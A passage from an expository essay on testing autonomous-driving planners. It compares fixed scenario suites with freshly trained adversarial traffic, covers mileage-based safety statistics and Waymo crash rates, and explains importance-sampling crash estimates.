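Researchers can also inspect each failure to determine its cause, as Hallgarten and colleagues did for 51 Val14 scenes in which PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, scored below 60. In 20 of them, the simulator caused the low score by starting the car off the road or too close to an obstacle, or by making an object suddenly appear in front of it. In another eight, other vehicles did something unrealistically unsafe, such as running a red light. More than half of the low scores were therefore weak evidence of how well the planner drives. A fresh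 adversary in the same simulator might learn to trigger such faults, so the crashes it causes need inspecting too.

### How scores depend on the suite

Nie and colleagues published a table of planner scores in July 2026, together with their method for training attackers from a traffic model. These are the results for six existing planners, with the first two suites in non-reactive mode:

| Planner | Val14 | Test14-hard | InterPlan10 |
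|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 65.08 | 41.81 |
| Flow Planner | 90.43 | 76.47 | 35.42 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 75.99 | 24.75 |
| Plan-R1 | 88.98 | 77.45 | 40.95 |
| PLUTO | 88.89 | 70.03 | 42.87 |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 69.70 | 33.00 |

PDM-Closed ranks first of the six on Val14, second on InterPlan10 and last on Test14-hard. Its score there is low partly because Cheng and colleagues built the suite by running PDM-Closed on 100 scenes of each of 14 types and keeping the 20 of each type in which it did worst. The scenes are also somewhat harder in general, since a car that follows the human driver's recorded path scores 93.53 on Val14 and 85.96 on Test14-hard. But PDM-Closed's score drops much more, by almost 28 points.

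Another cause of the low InterPlan score is that PDM-Closed can't change lanes. In the lane-change scenes that Hallgarten's group designed, it never reached the goal lane, but it didn't crash and still scored 62. At accident sites it scored zero because it stopped behind the wreck and stayed there. A test that counted only crashes would miss these serious faults.

The three scores show how much a result depends on the choice of suite. They don't measure exploitability, because nobody trained the traffic to defeat PDM-Closed and nobody knows what the best possible planner would score in these scenes.

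The same thing happens in CARLA. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) reports that the planners MTR+MPC and TF++ score 100.0 and 97.5 on a suite of 42 routes. On longer routes through one of the simulated towns, TF++ leads by 89.0 to 78.4. Planners with similar scores can also fail in quite different ways.

### Why a low failure rate can hide a weakness

Suppose a suite contains traffic behaviours α₁, α₂ and so on, and behaviour αᵢ makes up a share pᵢ of the scenes. If all of them belong to the adversary class, then the policy's average loss on the suite satisfies

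$$\sum_i p_i\,L(\pi,\alpha_i)\;\le\;W(\pi)$$

The average loss over a suite is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and it can be far below it. In the earlier example of hard braking and cut-ins, suppose a suite has 95 braking scenes for every five cut-ins. The driver who always keeps a long gap crashes in 3.4% of these scenes, and the driver who is always ready to swerve crashes in 24%. The long-gap driver's average crash rate is about seven times lower, but its worst-case crash rate is higher, at 30% compared with 25%.

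Real scenario suites can also test some driving skills much more than others. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, found that following the lane and checking for collisions is enough for a near-perfect score on Val14. Traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is predictable and cooperative, so a planner seldom has to work out what another driver will do.

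Developers can also tune their planners to a suite, and sometimes they build its scoring into the planner. PDM-Closed generates 15 candidate paths with the IDM rule, rates them for rule compliance, progress and comfort, and follows the best one. Those criteria are close to nuPlan's own, and nuPlan's reactive traffic also follows IDM. Distelzweig and colleagues go further in the baseline planner for their new benchmark. When no rule-based path is acceptable, a learned policy suggests several actions, and the planner rates them with the benchmark's own scoring formula. This is sensible if the formula describes good driving, but the advantage it gives the planner on that benchmark may not carry over to another.

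Tuning can happen unintentionally. Suppose a team develops 20 versions of a planner, and each would fail in 2% of situations like those in Val14. If they fail in different scenes, the average version fails in about 22 of the 1,118, but the best version will typically fail in only about 14. If the team publishes that version's result, it will report a failure rate of about 1.3%, although the version is no better than the others. Testing the chosen version on new scenes would remove the bias, as it would when a tester picks the strongest of many attackers.

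Stored adversarial scenes avoid some of these problems, but an attack that defeated an older policy was not developed against the new one. SafeBench makes this worse by discarding every scene in which fewer than two of its four drivers crashed. This removes scenes that are dangerous to none of them, but it also removes scenes that expose a fault particular to one driver, which are the kind a fresh adversary is trained to find.

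The rule also affects how to read the results. The researchers report collision rates between 60% and 83% for four drivers with the same algorithms and inputs as the drivers they used to select the scenes. If these are the same drivers and behave the same way again, selection alone guarantees an average collision rate of at least 50%. The benchmark is more informative about a driver that wasn't used to choose the scenes.

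### Policies that expect cooperation

Changing the traffic in a suite can expose overfitting that new roads and starting positions would not. BehaviorBench, which Distelzweig's group introduced in May 2026, has 1,000 busy scenes and 1,000 random ones from Waymo recordings. Each scene can run with eight kinds of traffic, none of which adapts to the policy under test. They include IDM, replayed recordings, a model that imitates human drivers, and learned drivers with cautious, normal or aggressive styles.

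The researchers trained policies by self-play for 100 billion steps and tested them at several points during training. In the busy scenes, the policies caused almost no crashes when copies of a self-play policy drove the other cars. In IDM traffic, they caused crashes about ten times as often, and further training did not steadily improve this. SMART, the model that imitates human drivers, also crashed more often in IDM traffic when it was tested, so the traffic may explain part of the increase.

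The benchmark's overall score shows the problem less clearly. A self-play policy's score fell 22%, from 59.5 in self-play traffic to 46.7 in IDM traffic. The score of the rule-based PDM planner, which never trained by self-play, fell 17%, from 29.1 to 24.0. The overall score also depends on reaching the goal and driving smoothly, so it can hide an important change in crash rate.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (August 2026), Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. The policies had trained only with copies of themselves, which had learned the same habits.

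Routes in CARLA with scripted traffic exposed one form of this. The policy would pull out to pass a stopped vehicle while another was coming the other way. Both cars braked in time, but then neither gave way, so the policy's car got stuck. Cars got stuck in 17% of the runs, and such stand-offs were one of two reasons.

In Waymax, a simulator that uses recorded Waymo scenes, the better-scoring of the two policies collided in 2.2% of scenes with IDM traffic. The researchers examined 56 of these failures. In 14%, the policy hit a vehicle that braked ahead of it or came from the side. In another 11%, it moved into a vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. A further 20% were caused largely by the simulator, because a vehicle appeared in front of the policy's car or inside it.

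The group's own right-of-way tests gave no such warning. The group built 63 scenes in which two cars, both driven by the policy, would collide at a junction or roundabout if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road wrongly gave way to the one on the side road. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene. The cars were therefore evidently following a shared habit instead of the traffic rules, and a human driver coming out of the side road would not know that habit.

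Even without an adversary, these suites revealed a real weakness because their traffic behaved differently from the policy. Nobody trained an adversary against these policies, so it is still unknown how much damage one could do by exploiting that weakness.

### Scripted scenes compared with planner-specific attacks

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether attacks aimed at one planner are more useful than scripted dangerous scenarios. They used the attacks to train two planners that drive from camera images, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, then scored both on a fixed suite.

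Searching for attacks on such a planner directly would mean producing realistic video for every attempt. The researchers avoided this by building a stand-in for each planner:

$$\hat\pi(b)=f_{\text{head}}\big(A_\theta(b)\big)$$

b contains the true positions of the vehicles and lanes, and f_head is a frozen copy of the part of the planner that chooses a path. The small network A_θ translates b into the form that f_head normally receives from the cameras. Leaving out the cameras is reasonable because DiffusionDrive had already detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, so the planning was usually at fault.

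The procedure for making training scenes had four steps:

1. Adjust the acceleration and steering of one attacking vehicle to bring it into the path that the stand-in plans to take. The stand-in replans as the attacker moves.
2. Sort the attacks by approach angle and timing, so that the search doesn't keep returning the same kind of crash.
3. Hold the attacker's path fixed and compute an escape. Reject the scene if no escape clears the attacker by 4 metres after a one-second reaction delay, which happened with 15% of attacks.
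4. Turn 50 of the remaining scenes into video and train the real planner on them, with the escape as the correct answer.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same planners on 50 scripted scenes with stationary or oncoming vehicles, and on 50 scenes from Challenger, a program that produces near misses without aiming at any planner. They tested every version on NeuroNCAP, a fixed suite of stationary, frontal and side collision scenarios. These are the collision rates, averaged over three training runs except for the original planners:

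| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Scripted | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Challenger-style | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks on the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Each planner improved most with attacks aimed at itself. The advantage over attacks aimed at the other planner was 3.5 points for SparseDrive and 11.6 for DiffusionDrive. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and sudden braking.

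The comparison with scripted scenes is harder to interpret because those scenes were labelled with a different kind of escape. When Seyam and colleagues relabelled them with the kind used for their own attacks, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%. Its rate was the same after training on attacks aimed at SparseDrive, so those attacks helped DiffusionDrive no more than the relabelled scripted scenes did.

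The study also shows that a suite's results can mislead when the planner was trained on that suite's style of scene. In Challenger's own test, the planner proposes paths but doesn't drive them. DiffusionDrive had its lowest collision rate on that test, 0.63%, after training on Challenger-style scenes. The same training produced its highest collision rate on NeuroNCAP, 38.8%, where the planner has to drive. A team that used only the Challenger test would have chosen the version that collided most often on NeuroNCAP.

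The 12.2% and 19.2% don't estimate how exploitable the retrained planners still are, because the study doesn't include a new search against them. The earlier search may also have missed many successful attacks, since the stand-ins missed 43% of SparseDrive's collisions and 46% of DiffusionDrive's on ordinary recorded scenes. With only two planners, it is also hard to tell how much planner-specific attacks usually help.

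### Suites as regression tests

Fresh adversaries have drawbacks that fixed suites don't. Each adversary is fitted to one policy, so two policies never face quite the same test. Training one takes far more compute than running stored scenes, and a failed training run can make a weak policy look strong. Seyam's group needed about 30 GPU-hours to find attacks on each planner even with the stand-in, and estimated that a search using the real planner and video would take about 4,300 GPU-hours.

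A suite is therefore the better regression test, meaning a check that a new version still does everything the old one did. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example. Its method returns to an earlier moment in a self-play policy's failed runs, looks for a different driving style that would have succeeded, and trains the policy to imitate the successful attempts. The paper compares this method with the same amount of extra self-play, using the 1,000 busy BehaviorBench scenes in all eight kinds of traffic, or 8,000 runs in total.

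| Result with the original policy | Share of runs | Successful after more self-play | Successful after CounterPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal safely | 68.4% | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Ran out of time | 23.1% | 4.9% | 45.9% |
| Caused a collision | 3.8% | 30.0% | 38.9% |
| Had a collision it didn't cause | 4.5% | 9.3% | 38.0% |

CounterPlay fixed about 850 runs that had timed out but broke about 270 that had succeeded. The average benchmark score alone, which rose from 58.5 to 66.6, would have hidden those losses. Because the scenes stay the same, a developer can list all 270 and look for a common cause. Training a fresh adversary for each version would produce different situations, so the developer couldn't make such a list.

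The repairs don't show that the new policy is harder to exploit. Most of them concern a driver that waited too long for a gap, and a driver that waits less could be easier or harder to attack.

Developers can combine both kinds of test by adding every successful attack from a fresh adversary to the suite. Later versions of the policy then have to withstand these attacks, but passing shows only that the stored attacks no longer work. KataGo, for example, learned to beat the stored ring attack and still lost to new versions of it. If developers save only the attacker's path, a new policy may avoid the crash just by reaching the junction half a second later. Saving the adversary's network makes the test harder because the attacker can react to the change in timing.

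## What crash rates show

A crash rate is an average over the traffic a car meets, while exploitability depends on the most damaging adversary in the class. A policy can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as ARC's follower with one co-trained adversary did.

If behaviour αᵢ makes up a share pᵢ of the encounters in ordinary traffic, the crash rate per encounter is

$$R(\pi)=\sum_i p_i\,L(\pi,\alpha_i)$$

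where L is the probability of a crash. A suite's average has the same form, but there the designers choose the shares. Nobody can calculate the worst case from the crash rate, or the crash rate from the worst case, without knowing how often each behaviour occurs.

Suppose one policy crashes in three of every million encounters, whatever the other vehicles do. A second policy crashes only when another car makes one particular manoeuvre, which occurs in one encounter in 100,000 and causes a crash 30% of the time. Its crash rate is also three per million (0.3 × 1/100,000). But a hostile driver who made the manoeuvre every time would cause 300,000 crashes per million encounters with the second policy and only three with the first.

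A low crash rate does limit how dangerous common behaviours can be. No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total, and

$$L(\pi,\alpha_i)\le \frac{R(\pi)}{p_i}$$

At a rate of three crashes per million encounters, a behaviour that appears in 1% of encounters can cause a crash in at most 0.03% of those encounters, but one that appears in fewer than three encounters per million could cause a crash every time.

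### How much driving rules out a weakness

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. In the simplest case, the cars never fail during the test. If the true failure rate is f per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of f or more with confidence C, the cars therefore need

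$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

failure-free miles. The formula works equally well for encounters. With f at three per million and C at 95%, n is about 999,000, so ruling out a weakness like the second policy's takes roughly a million crash-free encounters.

Kalra and Paddock used the rates for American drivers in 2013 as their benchmarks:

| What the cars have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
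|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the benchmark, if they never fail | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the benchmark, if theirs is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that cars are safe, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they go on sale.

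Crashes from other causes make a rare weakness harder to notice. Suppose a car already has 20 crashes per million encounters and the manoeuvre raises this to 23. Even a developer who knows the old rate exactly would need roughly 15 million encounters for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

The traffic has to be representative too. In a discussion of the RAND result on a system safety mailing list, Thomas (2016) pointed out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the mileage counts only if the cars drive under the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers. If the manoeuvre happens mostly on motorways and the test cars avoid motorways, a million crash-free encounters are little evidence about how they handle it.

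*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list post, criticises the RAND approach for ignoring everything about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car drives in traffic, so the mileage adds to confidence they already have. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the car has the weakness, and that without the weakness it would never crash. After a million crash-free encounters, that chance falls to about 0.6%. A developer who started at 50% would still see a chance of about 5%.

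A fresh-adversary test could supply some of this earlier evidence. If the adversary has already found a weakness, however, crash-free driving cannot disprove it, however long it continues, and can only show that the manoeuvre that exposes it is rare.

### Crash rates of a deployed fleet

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, now has enough mileage for some of these comparisons. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. These are its crash rates per million miles, whoever was at fault:

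| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals come from a simple calculation that uses the number of Waymo crashes and treats the human rate as exact. The first interval is the widest because it is based on only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

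The benchmark covers all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. It also includes an estimate of injury crashes not reported to the police. The methods come from peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

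Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report even very minor contacts involving driverless cars, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police. To make a fair comparison, independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read descriptions of 736 incidents from several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). Other companies don't publish the mileage needed for the same comparison (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

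The choice of benchmark can matter more than these intervals suggest. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Adding unreported crashes to the lower figure would raise it only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because Waymo gives extra weight to busy areas and because the two analyses draw the city's boundary differently. Waymo's own rate there, 0.67, is below both benchmarks, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

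Deaths are still too rare to support a conclusion. The fleet's mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure assumes the cars have no fatal crashes and uses a national benchmark that includes freeways. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes.

The crash studies aren't evidence for or against adversarial co-training, because they don't describe how Waymo's software learned to drive. They also compare the software with the average for human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, whereas the game value depends on the best possible driver.

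The fleet's record limits how often some weaknesses can have led to injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so a behaviour they meet once every 100,000 miles can't have led to an injury crash more than about 7% of the time. But a behaviour they meet less than once every 1.5 million miles could have led to one every time. These limits apply to the average across all the software versions that drove those miles, and the current version could be better or worse.

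Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second case is closer to an adversarial test because another driver creates the danger. But those drivers made their mistakes independently of Waymo's software, whereas a freshly trained adversary would search for the mistakes that the software handles worst.

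### Estimating a crash rate from adversarial traffic

Testers can measure a low crash rate with much less driving if they make dangerous behaviour more common and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let x be everything that the surrounding traffic does in one encounter, P(x) its probability in natural traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. I(x) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The natural crash rate is then

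$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[I(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[I(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

In other words, the more the test exaggerates how often a situation occurs, the less each resulting crash counts.

The manoeuvre that appears in one natural encounter in 100,000 could appear in one test encounter in ten. It would then be 10,000 times as common as in real traffic, so each resulting crash would count as 1/10,000 of a crash. In 10,000 test encounters, the manoeuvre would appear about 1,000 times and cause about 300 crashes. Their weighted total would be 0.03 crashes, and dividing by 10,000 encounters gives the correct rate of three per million. Seeing 300 such crashes in natural traffic would take about 100 million encounters.

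Real traffic involves many vehicles making one decision after another, so it is hard to choose which behaviours to make more common. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) left most of the traffic natural and trained the surrounding vehicles to make occasional adversarial moves. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) improved the training by discarding moments when a crash was not realistically possible.

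The 2023 method rewards the traffic based on the variance of the crash-rate estimate, not for causing as many crashes as possible. A crash has a large weight if it is more common in real traffic than in the test. Such crashes bring a large penalty, which trains the traffic to produce those situations more often.

In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres per episode on a two-lane highway. The results were:

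| | Natural traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes run | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Crashes per million episodes, before weighting | 0.158 | 3,210 |
| Episodes needed for a set precision | 190 million | 91,000 |

The adversarial traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as natural traffic. By weighting the results, Feng and colleagues recovered the natural crash rate with about 2,100 times fewer episodes. The same adversarial traffic, without further training, also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving model. The team then used the approach on two test tracks with a real car that responded to virtual traffic.

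The 3,210 crashes per million occurred in traffic trained to make an estimate precise. This figure is neither the car's natural crash rate nor its worst case. An adversary trained only to cause crashes might cause far more of them.

### Why a fresh adversary can't supply the rate

A fresh adversary usually settles on the few attacks that work best, and weighting can't restore the situations it never tries. Take the driver who always keeps a long gap and crashes in 2% of hard-braking episodes and 30% of cut-ins. Suppose natural traffic contains 999 hard brakings for every cut-in, and consider only these two dangers:

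- The driver's natural crash rate is 0.999 × 2% + 0.001 × 30%, or about 2.03%.
- A fresh adversary that always cuts in produces a crash rate of 30%, about 15 times too high.
- Weighting those crashes by the natural frequency of cut-ins gives 0.001 × 30%, or 0.03%, which is far too low because the adversary never brakes hard.

The weighted figure is still useful as a lower bound on the natural crash rate, since cut-ins alone account for 0.03%. But calculating it requires a good estimate of how often the attack occurs naturally, which is hard to get when the attack consists of several moves. If each of five moves has a 1% chance of following the one before, the probability of the whole sequence is one in 10 billion. A small error in each estimate can then change the answer a great deal.

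Training an adversary to cause more crashes can make the estimate of the natural crash rate worse. Feng and colleagues tried a version in which the traffic learned from episodes generated by its own latest policy. The crash rate rose substantially during training, but the resulting test underestimated the natural rate.

The same study includes an adversary trained only to cause crashes. It controlled the eight vehicles nearest the tested car and earned 20 points for each crash and nothing otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, while the version that discarded uneventful moments learned to cause more crashes. A fresh adversary trained by the ordinary method would have had a large shortfall. Discarding uneventful moments is therefore useful for worst-case tests too, although the resulting crash rate is not an estimate of the natural one.

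### When other road users adapt

Both fleet statistics and weighted tests rely on traffic staying much as it was, but driverless cars may change it. If a car reliably brakes for anyone who cuts in, cutting in front of it is less risky than cutting in front of an impatient driver. Pedestrians could reason the same way before stepping into the road, and someone who wants to block the car may only need to stand in front of it.

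*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* presents a simulation of natural traffic and acknowledges that people might drive differently around an automated vehicle, which the simulation may need to account for. This change in driving behavior would alter the shares pᵢ in the crash rate and the natural probabilities P(x) in a weighted test.

Suppose people learn that the 30% manoeuvre usually gets them ahead of a driverless car, and they start using it in one encounter in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000. The manoeuvre then causes 300 crashes per million encounters instead of three. The software and its worst case haven't changed, so a fresh-adversary test that had found the manoeuvre would have given the same 30% before and after.

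A cumulative crash rate would be slow to reflect this. After 10 million encounters at the old frequency and one million at the new one, the manoeuvre would have caused about 330 crashes, or 30 per million encounters, which is a tenth of the current rate. Waymo publishes cumulative figures because splitting the mileage into shorter periods makes each estimate less precise. However, recent miles make up a growing share of the total as the fleet expands.

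Crash reports offer only indirect evidence about whether people are exploiting Waymo's caution. In the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, the Waymo car was the striking vehicle in 11 and standing still in 28. In two-vehicle crashes, it ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. It was struck from behind 40% less often, but the 95% interval runs from 65% less to 3% more.

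Waymo's larger dataset has a similar pattern. The company's cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, compared with 169 expected for human drivers, a reduction of 48%. For collisions between vehicles at intersections, the reduction was 96%.

One would expect this if people were cutting in front of the cars and forcing them to brake suddenly, but also without any exploitation, since a careful driver can more easily avoid hitting the car ahead than being hit from behind. Drivers following a Waymo may also misjudge when it will brake. The crash counts can't separate these explanations because they don't include the other driver's intentions.

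Most exploitation of a cautious car wouldn't appear in crash data. If someone cuts in and the car brakes in time, it is only briefly delayed, and if people surround the car, it stops. A better measure would be how often other vehicles cut in front of driverless cars, compared with human-driven cars on the same streets at the same times. Developers could multiply the frequency of cut-ins by the probability of a crash when a freshly trained adversary performs the same manoeuvre, and repeat the calculation as people's behaviour changes.
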